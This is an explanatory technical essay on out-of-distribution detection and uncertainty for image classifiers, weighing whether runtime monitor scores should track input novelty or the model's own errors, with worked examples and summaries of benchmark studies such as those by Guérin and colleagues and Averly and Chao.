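# Should out-of-distribution scores track a model's errors? Novelty, epistemic uncertainty and performance under input perturbations

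## Novelty, uncertainty and error: three quantities measured on one input

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. It is mainly used in runtime monitors, which score each input to a model in use and withhold the prediction when the score crosses a threshold. The related field of uncertainty quantification produces scores for how uncertain a model is. Engineers use both types of score as warnings that a prediction may be wrong, but predictions can also be correct on unusual inputs and wrong on ordinary ones.

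In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-34, a common image-classifying neural network, on photographs brightened by increasing factors. The photographs came from the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Yet it labelled one photograph of a cat correctly at every factor up to 4, and it mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog.

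The washed-out cat is an unusual input, at least if the training set contains only ordinary photographs. Whether it is unusual depends only on the picture and the training data, so replacing the ResNet with a different classifier would not change the answer.

The model's uncertainty is a separate quantity. The model outputs ten probabilities, one per class, and is unsure to the extent that it spreads probability over several classes. It can be confident when the input is unfamiliar or its answer is wrong. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. On the CIFAR-10 images that their network misclassified, the predicted class had an average probability of 80%.

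The third quantity is error, or whether the model's prediction is wrong. The model is right about the cat, but checking this requires the true label, which a monitor in deployment does not have, so a score has to stand in for it. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) restates this more loosely as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. The scope includes the bright cat but not the plain frog.

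### Distributions and shifts

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. These definitions depend on where an input came from rather than how odd it looks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift. In practice, researchers can't determine an input's origin from the input alone, so they treat the test images that belong with the training set as ID and another collection, or an altered copy, as OOD. They then measure how well the two groups are separated by a novelty score, a number that grows as an input becomes less like the training data.

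Two kinds of distribution shift matter here. Under a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels stay valid. Examples include blur, a new sensor and, from Li and colleagues, typed characters in place of handwritten ones and cartoons in place of photographs. Under a semantic shift, the inputs come from classes the model never trained on, such as an aeroplane shown to a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Every answer available to that network is wrong, so novelty guarantees error on such inputs. Covariate shift does not guarantee error, as the brightened cat shows. The boundary between the two is not sharp. For example, Guérin and colleagues ask whether their most heavily brightened image of a dog still counts as a dog.

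Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. The survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes the mainstream view that a classifier should generalise across covariate shift and that detection is for new classes. They allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse any input that departs from its training conditions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) places covariate shifts on a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and accepts that no universal line separates the shifts a model should handle from those it should reject. One alternative is to sort shifted inputs by how the model performs on them, a criterion that *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits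 to Averly and Chao. Under this criterion, the same photograph can be OOD for one network but not for another.

### Risk, noise and excess risk

"Wrong" needs a more careful definition than a single hit or miss. Let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is once the true outcome is known. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define the pointwise risk of a predictor $f$ at an input $x$ as its expected loss there, taken over the outcomes that can follow from that input:

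$$R(f,x) = \mathbb{E}_{P(Y \mid X=x)}\big[\ell(Y, f(x))\big].$$

Averaging the pointwise risk over a whole distribution of inputs gives the generalisation error, the figure that a test-set accuracy or mean error estimates.

Part of the risk may be impossible to remove. If the outcome is random even when the input is fully known, the best possible predictor, called the Bayes predictor, still incurs some loss. Its pointwise risk is the aleatoric uncertainty $A(x)$. The rest of the model's risk, $R(f,x) - A(x)$, is its excess risk, which Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) call regret in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. Both groups use excess risk to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more data or a better model.

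With squared loss the split is exact and easy to see. Suppose the outcome at $x$ has mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Write the error as $Y - f(x) = (Y - \mu(x)) + (\mu(x) - f(x))$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $Y$ lies above its mean as much as below it, and so

$$R(f,x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2.$$

The noise variance is the aleatoric part. The squared gap between the prediction and the true mean is the excess risk.

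Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a bus trip will take. On a quiet morning the trip takes 8 or 12 minutes with equal chance, so the mean is 10 and the variance is 4. The model predicts 13. Its squared errors are 25 and 1, which average to 13, matching the formula's 4 + 3² = 13. On an evening with roadworks the trip takes 20 or 32 minutes with equal chance, so the mean is 26 and the variance is 36. The model predicts 27, so its risk is 36 + 1² = 37. The evening has a much higher risk than the morning but a lower excess risk, 1 against 9, because the model is almost as good there as any model could be.

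In the same example, a shift in the input distribution need not increase the generalisation error. The error is 25 when the two conditions are equally common, but it drops to 19 if the timetable changes and three trips in four fall on quiet mornings. One observed error is also weak evidence of risk. A morning trip that happens to take 12 minutes gives a squared error of only 1, although its risk is 13.

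For a classifier, a natural loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the pointwise risk is the probability of a wrong label. If a picture has one undisputed label, the aleatoric part is zero and all the risk is excess risk. Another common choice is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. For this loss, the aleatoric part is the entropy of the true label distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones. Ordinary datasets have only one label per input, which isn't enough to separate these parts. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use images that many people have labelled, and treat the distribution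 of their answers as the true label distribution.

A warning score is often used for selective prediction, in which the model can abstain on some inputs to lower its error on the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. In the bus example, at a coverage of one half, a model whose score follows the risk abstains on the roadworks evening, which leaves an average loss of 13. If the score follows the excess risk, the model abstains on the quiet morning instead, which leaves an average loss of 37, of which only 1 was avoidable.

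### How the common scores work

A classifying network produces one unbounded number per class, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. **Maximum softmax probability**, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value counts as a warning.

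The **energy score** skips the division. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, usually 1, and treat high energy as the mark of an OOD input. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a top probability of about 0.98 and an energy of about −5.02. Subtract 3 from each logit and the probability does not move, while the energy rises to −2.02. So the energy retains the overall size of the logits, which softmax throws away. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network assigned top probabilities of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

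**Mahalanobis distance** works one layer earlier, on the features, the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the training features of each class to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. For a new input with features $\phi(x)$, the score is the squared distance to the nearest centre,

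$$\min_c \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance makes a step count for less in directions where the training features already vary a lot.

The **likelihood** score needs a second model, a generative one that learns the distribution of the training inputs without labels and assigns a probability density to each new input. Low density suggests novelty. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1994 proposal by Bishop and shows that it can fail. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 for the paper needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for images of house numbers. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. Later methods try to correct this. One is typicality, which *OOD Detection for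 EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) describes as the gap between an input's negative log-likelihood and the average for familiar data. An input can therefore be flagged as novel for being too probable as well as too improbable.

The last of the common scores is **disagreement within an ensemble**. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points, and average their predicted probabilities. The usual measure of their disagreement is the mutual information, which Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, write for an ensemble as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. With $M$ members predicting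 $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m).$$

Suppose two members each assign probabilities to two classes. If both answer 50/50, the average is 50/50, the two entropies are equal and $I$ is zero, because the members agree that both classes are equally likely. If one answers 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is still 50/50, but each member is fairly confident and $I$ is about 0.37 (in natural-log units). The averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish these cases. Paplhám and colleagues note that, under an exact Bayesian treatment, mutual information is the expected excess risk under log loss. With a handful of networks, it only approximates that risk.

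Softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance are all computed from the monitored classifier, so replacing the classifier changes the score. Mahalanobis distance measures novelty only in the features the network learned for separating its own classes, so it can miss inputs that are unusual in other ways. Likelihood and typicality are model-agnostic scores. They do not involve the classifier, so every predictor trained on the same data gets the same score for the same input. How ensemble disagreement relates to the monitored model depends on the set-up. If the ensemble makes the predictions, the score comes from the monitored model. If it runs alongside a single deployed network, the score reflects how networks of that kind tend to vary and may miss what is peculiar to the one in use.

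How a score is derived does not determine what it is useful for. Researchers can test how well a likelihood detects errors, or how well a softmax probability detects new classes.

### AUROC and rank correlation

Most such tests report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Suppose two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two ID inputs score 0.7 and 0.2. The OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible OOD-ID pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare scores on different scales.

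An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which two groups it separates. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat error detection and OOD detection as two separate problems. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, their softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.87 at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, and 0.91 at ranking the dataset's own test images above photographs of scenes from another dataset. The two values are close here, but they need not be. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a user has to pick one. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax probability with energy on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six OOD datasets rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. Yet at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the share of OOD images that were also accepted fell from 51% to 33%.

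AUROC requires two groups, but many questions are about degree, such as whether a score rises as the error rises. Spearman rank correlation tests this by replacing each list of values with its ranks and measuring how well the ranks agree. It is +1 when both lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when neither order helps predict the other. For the brightened photographs, the network's error rate at the four brightness levels was 6.3%, 19.6%, 44.8% and 62.1%. A score whose average rose at every step would have a Spearman correlation of +1 with the error, however small the steps. If the average rose up to factor 3 and then fell at factor 4, but stayed above its value at factor 2, the correlation would be 0.8. A perturbation sweep alters the same inputs at increasing strengths and records the score and the error at each.

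### Which quantity should the score follow?

A score that tracks novelty would flag the bright cat and pass the plain frog, while one that tracked error perfectly would do the reverse. Which of these should a monitor be designed to do?

Guérin and colleagues hold that the score should follow the particular model's errors, because a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong predictions. The opposing view is that the score should follow novelty, meaning whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues consider this the real question of OOD detection and hold that scores built from a classifier do not answer it. Paplhám and colleagues hold that no single target is right in general, and that researchers must first state the decision the score is meant to support.

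## The case that a warning score should follow the model's own errors

Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy for error detection that rests on the belief that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on all others. Researchers need a proxy when the real goal is hard to measure, but here they can measure errors directly by running the network on a labelled dataset and counting its mistakes.

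Two other groups reached the same view at about the same time. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noticed that most OOD detection papers state the aim of catching a classifier's failures but test only whether a score can pick out images from another dataset. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, started from the dispute over whether a detector should react to covariate shift.

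### What a monitor should accept and reject

Guérin and colleagues describe a perfect monitor as one that accepts every input within the model's scope, meaning those the model answers correctly, and rejects all others. They call the task of approximating this monitor out-of-model-scope detection. A perfect novelty detector instead accepts an input exactly when it comes from the training distribution.

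Averly and Chao call their version model-specific OOD detection. They use the same rule, rejecting whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong, but they sort the inputs by source, which makes it easy to see where the rule disagrees with novelty detection.

| Input | Perfect novelty detector | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, model correct | accept | accept |
| Familiar, model wrong | accept | reject |
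| Covariate shift, model correct | reject | accept |
| Covariate shift, model wrong | reject | reject |
| New class | reject | reject |

There is no dispute that a warning score should flag new classes, because the model cannot be right about them. For covariate shift, Averly and Chao argue that the older policy of rejecting every shifted image assumes a classifier that always fails on such images, while the older policy of accepting them all assumes one that never fails. Real classifiers fall in between, so the decision to accept or reject has to be made separately for each image.

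Jaeger and colleagues themselves limit the argument to cases where a classifier is making predictions. In pure anomaly detection, such as searching unlabelled data for oddities, there are no predictions that could be wrong, so a score can only detect novelty.

### False alarms and missed errors

Brightening the CIFAR-10 photographs reduced the ResNet-34's accuracy from 93.7% to as low as 37.9%. These photographs illustrate the consequences of the two disputed rows of the table. Suppose a monitor receives the 10,000 original test images and 10,000 copies brightened by a factor of 2, 3 or 4, and detects the brightening perfectly. It would reject every copy and accept every original.

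| Brightness factor | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,040 | 1,960 | 630 |
| 3 | 5,520 | 4,480 | 630 |
| 4 | 3,790 | 6,210 | 630 |

At factor 2, about 80% of the predictions the monitor rejects are correct. Guérin and colleagues describe such false alarms as a loss of availability, which in engineering means a system's readiness to deliver its service. The 630 missed errors are the ones that threaten safety. They are the network's mistakes on ordinary photographs, so better detection of brightness can't reduce their number.

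The example also shows that the label "OOD" can be arbitrary. No brightness factor marks a natural boundary, so whoever builds the test has to choose one. If they call factor 2 familiar and factor 3 unfamiliar, the perfect novelty detector classifies 10,000 images differently, but the network makes the same mistakes as before.

### Why one score cannot fit two models

Two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes. If only one of them is right about an input, a perfect monitor must accept the input for that network and reject it for the other. A model-agnostic score is the same for both networks, so a monitor that applies a single threshold to it makes the same decision for both and is wrong for one of them. If $d$ is the share of inputs on which exactly one network is right, this monitor's error rates for the two networks add up to at least $d$.

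ImageNet-A is an offshoot of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. It consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified, so the ResNet-50 scored 0% on it in Averly and Chao's tests. A vision transformer, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, scored 20.8%. A monitor that tracks each model's errors should therefore reject every image for the ResNet but accept 20.8% of them for the transformer. If both models receive the same verdicts, each verdict on that 20.8% is wrong for one of them, so at least one model receives wrong verdicts on at least 10.4% of the images.

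Giving each network its own threshold does not fix the problem with a shared score. Every input accepted under the stricter threshold would also be accepted under the looser one, but the inputs that two networks get right seldom nest in this way. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe beat the transformer on ImageNet's sketches, by 29.9% to 29.4%, and lost to it on a set of artworks, cartoons and toys, by 42.8% to 44.0%. Each network must therefore have been right about some images that the other got wrong. These gaps are only a lower bound on how often just one network was right, because opposite mistakes cancel out in an average.

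The argument rules out a perfect shared score, but a shared score could still be useful. Some inputs are hard for every network, and a model-agnostic score may find many of them. Computing a score from the monitored network also doesn't guarantee that it predicts that network's errors well, so this has to be tested experimentally.

### Guérin and colleagues' experiments

Guérin and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. They paired each dataset's test images with nine OOD sets, for 27 pairings. Three sets held new classes from other datasets. Three were copies of the test images that had been brightened by a factor of 3, blurred or pixelated. The last three came from adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail. They used two architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, which gave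 54 scenarios.

The researchers first asked how much safety a perfect novelty detector would provide. They knew which images came from which set, so they simulated the detector's output instead of building one. They then compared that output with the network's errors using recall, the share of errors that the monitor rejects, and precision, the share of rejected inputs that are errors. Even on new classes, where novelty detection should work best, median recall was below 0.93. In most of these scenarios, the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower still for altered and attacked images. Precision was 1 by definition for new classes and substantially lower for the other types of images.

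These recall figures depend on the mix of images, and the mix in a benchmark probably makes novelty detection look too good. Suppose a network that is 93.7% accurate on familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of them. With the same 10,000 familiar images but only 100 from new classes, the network makes 730 errors and the detector catches 14%, because most errors are on familiar images when new classes are rare.

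Guérin and colleagues next compared six real monitors. The first three were maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance. Two more combined ReAct with softmax probability and with energy, respectively. ReAct clips the largest activations in the network's last layer before computing the logits. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. For each pair of monitors, they ran a statistical test across the 54 scenarios, once with novelty as the target and once with errors.

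Outside-the-Box had clearly the highest recall when monitors were scored on detecting the model's errors, but not when they were scored on detecting novelty. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearest for errors. A developer who chose a monitor from the novelty results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

The last experiment applied the argument to building monitors. Developers usually fit a monitor to the whole training set, which they treat as a sample of safe inputs. But the ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional map of the data these images often lay far from the rest of their class. A box drawn around all the training features has to be larger to include them, and the larger box then admits other inputs that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, the mean recall of a simple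 Outside-the-Box monitor rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, although their test detected a slight loss. The gain in recall is small but consistent across scenarios. They tried the change only on this monitor, because the monitor needs no threshold.

### Averly and Chao's experiments

Guérin and colleagues used small images and modest-sized networks. Averly and Chao ran a larger test on ImageNet, with six networks, four covariate shifts and eight sets of new classes. Five networks were trained on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, the ResNet-50 with the newer training recipe, and the vision transformer. The sixth was a ResNet-50 from CLIP, which was trained on a broad range of captioned images. They used it without further training.

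They compared maximum softmax probability with four newer scores. Maximum logit is the largest logit before softmax. Energy was described earlier. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the main directions of variation in the training data. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients in the last layer. For each score, they set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly. They then measured the share of familiar images misclassified by the network that the monitor also accepted.

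| Network | Accuracy | Softmax | Max. logit | Energy | ViM | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 63.4% | 71.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 61.7% | 70.7% | 74.9% | 78.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 60.9% | 70.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 80.9% | 66.5% | 72.2% | 94.4% | 85.1% | 99.2% |
| Vision transformer | 81.1% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 98.1% |
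| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 72.1% | 86.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 93.9% |

Plain softmax probability, the oldest of the five scores, accepted the fewest errors for every network, but the other four did poorly. Softmax still accepted around 60% of errors, compared with the 95% that a score carrying no information would accept at this threshold. Averly and Chao find its lead unsurprising, since training pushes the softmax output away from misclassification.

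Softmax was also generally the best at separating right from wrong answers under covariate shift, with exceptions such as the ordinary ResNet-50 on sketches, where maximum logit was slightly better. On new classes, no score was best overall. With the same network, ViM accepted 9% of texture images while softmax accepted 45%, but on photographs of places ViM accepted 72% and softmax 49%.

Changes in training could make a score fail completely. The energy score failed to flag 2.9% of house-number photographs with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 100% with the newer training recipe, even though the two networks had the same architecture and training photographs and the second was more accurate.

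Softmax has a weak reputation as a novelty detector partly because of how researchers set the threshold. They usually set it to accept 95% of familiar images, including those the network misclassifies. Misclassified images tend to have low softmax probabilities, so accepting them requires a lenient threshold, which also admits images of new classes. Softmax accepted 71.6% of the photographs of places under this convention, and GradNorm accepted 48.7%. When the monitor no longer had to accept the ResNet-50's mistakes, the figures fell to 48.8% and 44.8%. The stricter threshold rejects more familiar images, but Averly and Chao report that the network misclassifies most of the extra images rejected.

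On the artworks, cartoons and toys, CLIP classified 60.6% of images correctly and the ordinary ResNet-50 36.2%. When Averly and Chao used softmax to try to reject all these images, 92.3% were still accepted with CLIP and 71.6% with the ResNet. The monitor therefore does worse at detecting novelty with the more robust classifier, meaning the one more accurate under covariate shift, even though accepting more images is partly right for that classifier. Averly and Chao take this as a sign that model-agnostic detection of covariate shift is ill-posed. However, the pattern depends on CLIP. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, the vision transformer was the most accurate on these images and also had the fewest accepted, 54.2%.

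They also report that the more robust a network is, the easier it is to tell its right answers from its wrong ones under covariate shift. They measure this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for accepting correct answers. F1 rises with a network's accuracy $a$ even if the monitor accepts every image, because precision is then $a$, recall is 1, and F1 is $2a/(1+a)$. For the artworks, cartoons and toys, this baseline is 0.53 for the ResNet-50 and 0.75 for CLIP. With softmax as the monitor, the scores were 0.70 and 0.80, so softmax added 0.17 for the ResNet-50 and only 0.05 for CLIP. The results fit the claim better among the networks trained on ImageNet, where the gain from softmax grew from 0.13 for the ResNet-18, the least accurate on these images, to 0.18 for the transformer.

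### What other benchmarks of failure detection found

All of these results date from 2022 and 2023, and the monitors in them are older. A benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues from the same period covers a wider range of failures, including wildlife-camera photographs and microscope images of tissue as well as corrupted images and new classes. They score each method by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the inputs that a model still answers, averaged over all thresholds. They multiply it by 1,000, and lower is better. No method from the literature beat softmax probability across the whole range. With a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, softmax scored 9.8 and Mahalanobis distance 16.0. On a shift within the known classes of the wildlife photographs, the figures were 71 and 170. Mahalanobis distance did better where the new classes were very different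 from the old ones. For a network trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 objects, it scored 48.8 and softmax 52.7.

They also found a numerical fault that makes softmax look worse than it is. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 gave 82% of its test images a top probability that rounded to exactly 1, so those images could not be ranked by confidence. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

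Later work has mostly confirmed the split between the two targets. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that existing OOD scores did poorly at lowering the error rate among the answers a model keeps. Scores based on the margin between the top class and the others matched or outperformed softmax. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. Simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified images from familiar classes, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Other families of scores were best at detecting new classes, and which scores did best depended on the network and on how different those classes were from the familiar ones.

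Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the geometry of a network's features on training data to predict which scores would suit it, without any OOD images. When they learned to make these predictions on one type of convolutional network and applied them to another, the average shortfall from the best available score was 55–80% smaller than when always using the strongest single score. On a broader collection of ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size. The best score therefore depends on the trained network, but nobody can yet predict it reliably for networks in general.

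As of late 2026, softmax confidence remains competitive for detecting errors on familiar images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the alternative of altering an image mildly in six ways and trusting the prediction if it stays the same. Across 201 evaluations, this consistency score was worse on average than softmax at finding errors on clean images in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen features, the gap in AUROC was 0.057, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

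Confidence is a poor guide in the exceptions they found. Consistency added information on images corrupted by noise. It also separated clean images from adversarially attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.

A monitor that has to catch both ordinary mistakes and new classes may therefore need more than one score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, combine a novelty score with softmax probability and accept an input only if it passes a threshold on each. On ImageNet, pairing softmax with Mahalanobis distance lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve from 98 to 77 when the new classes were very different from the old ones, but only from 241 to 226 when they were similar. They choose the best pair of thresholds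 at each level of coverage using the test labels, so two scores can never do worse than one, and the improvements are upper limits. The result is still compatible with the position of Guérin and colleagues, because a novelty score can help to catch errors even when novelty is not the target.

### Errors that nobody can see in use

A warning score meant to follow the model's errors needs true labels only for evaluation. In deployment it works without them, just as a novelty detector works without being told an input's origin. Researchers can test a novelty detector with just a second collection of images, but to test an error detector under covariate shift, they need correct labels for the shifted images. Public datasets include such labels, and artificially blurred images keep the labels of the originals, but a hospital with a new scanner would have to pay experts to provide them.

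Choosing the threshold also requires labels. For every monitor that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F1 score, which requires knowing the right verdicts on the test inputs. This compares monitors fairly, but it overstates how well any of them would perform in use. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) make this complaint about OOD benchmarks in general in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. A benchmark can use a separate threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, whereas a deployed system has a single threshold, fixed before anyone knows what inputs it will receive.

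Using a network trained on CIFAR-100, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for softmax and ReAct on validation data with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then replaced CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits. The F1 score for accepting correct answers was 26.0 out of 100, compared with 31.9 for thresholds chosen with the test labels. Softmax alone lost less, scoring 24.4 instead of 27.2. Good error detection in a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but this doesn't favour novelty as a target, since a novelty score needs a threshold too.

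### Lucky answers

The definition of scope also counts every correct answer as a success, however the model arrived at it. At brightness factor 4, the ResNet-34 is right 37.9% of the time. If it recognised some of these images and guessed evenly among the ten classes on the rest, it would recognise 31% and guess another 6.9% correctly, so nearly a fifth of its correct answers would be luck. Real networks don't guess evenly, so the true share could be higher or lower. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor must accept the lucky guesses and reject the unlucky ones, even though there may be nothing in the image or the network to tell them apart. No real monitor could do that, and an engineer probably wouldn't want the lucky guesses accepted anyway. This is one reason some researchers want a warning on unfamiliar inputs even when the model is right.

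Replacing the single hit or miss with the pointwise risk only partly solves this problem. If the outcome is random, as with the bus trip, averaging over possible outcomes removes the luck. But when a picture has one undisputed label and the network always gives it the same answer, the risk at that picture is exactly 0 or 1, and a lucky guess has a risk of 0. To call the answer lucky, one has to look beyond that picture, for example at how the network does on similar ones.

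Guérin and colleagues discuss a definition under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. The images brightened by a factor of 4 would then be OOD for the ResNet-34 at any limit above 37.9%, including those it classifies correctly by luck. They point out that this makes OOD a property of a set rather than of a single image, so the definition can be used to detect that performance has dropped over the past week, but not to decide which predictions to reject. A monitor that judges each input separately needs an estimate of how often the model fails on similar inputs, and some methods train a second model to provide it.

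## Estimating the error directly: epistemic uncertainty as excess risk

The fullest version of this idea is Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), by Lahlou and colleagues. They run a trained model on data it has not seen, record its losses, and fit a second model to predict those losses. They then subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss, which leaves an estimate of the excess risk. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also uses excess risk as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and divides the aleatoric uncertainty into a part that a clarifying question could remove and a part that a model can avoid only by abstaining.

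### Limited data and the wrong kind of model

A learning method can only produce certain functions, which make up its hypothesis class. A straight-line fit, for example, can only produce straight lines. Let $h$ be the trained predictor and $h^*$ the member of the class with the lowest average risk. The excess risk of $h$ at an input $x$ then has two parts:

$$R(h,x) - A(x) = \underbrace{R(h,x) - R(h^*,x)}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{R(h^*,x) - A(x)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

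The limited-data part arises because the learner has a finite sample and finite computing time, and it tends to shrink as data accumulate. It can be negative at a single input, since $h^*$ is the best function on average but not necessarily at every input. The misspecification part arises when the class does not contain the Bayes predictor, so even its best member is wrong somewhere.

Suppose the true mean is $x^2$, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the learner fits straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. At $x = 1$ the true mean is 1, so the best line has an excess risk of (2/3)², or about 0.44, and more data of the same kind won't lower it. If five people each fit a line to their own large sample, they all get nearly the same flat line, so their disagreement at $x = 1$ is close to zero. A Bayesian learner's posterior, the probability distribution over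 functions given the data, also concentrates on the flat line, and its variance shrinks towards zero. Variance and disagreement measure how much the plausible functions differ, so they don't reflect an error that all of those functions share.

Lahlou and colleagues argue that misspecification matters even for neural networks, which can in principle represent almost any function, because regularisation, early stopping and the optimiser limit the functions that training reaches, especially when data are scarce. If these limits push every network in an ensemble towards the same mistake, the ensemble's disagreement stays low. Lahlou and colleagues count such errors as epistemic because new training examples in the right places can change which functions a network reaches and so reduce the bias.

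### The Gaussian-process example

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ encodes an assumption about how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. They fit the process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function lies far outside the band given by the standard deviation, so the fit badly underestimates the uncertainty there. When they add five points and fit the process again, the standard deviation falls to almost zero everywhere.

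The formula for the posterior variance explains why:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \Sigma)^{-1} k_x.$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, $k_x$ those between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\Sigma$ the noise variances. The formula contains no observed outcomes, so with a fixed kernel a new point can only lower the variance, however badly its outcome contradicts the earlier predictions. Outcomes affect the variance only if the user refits the kernel's settings.

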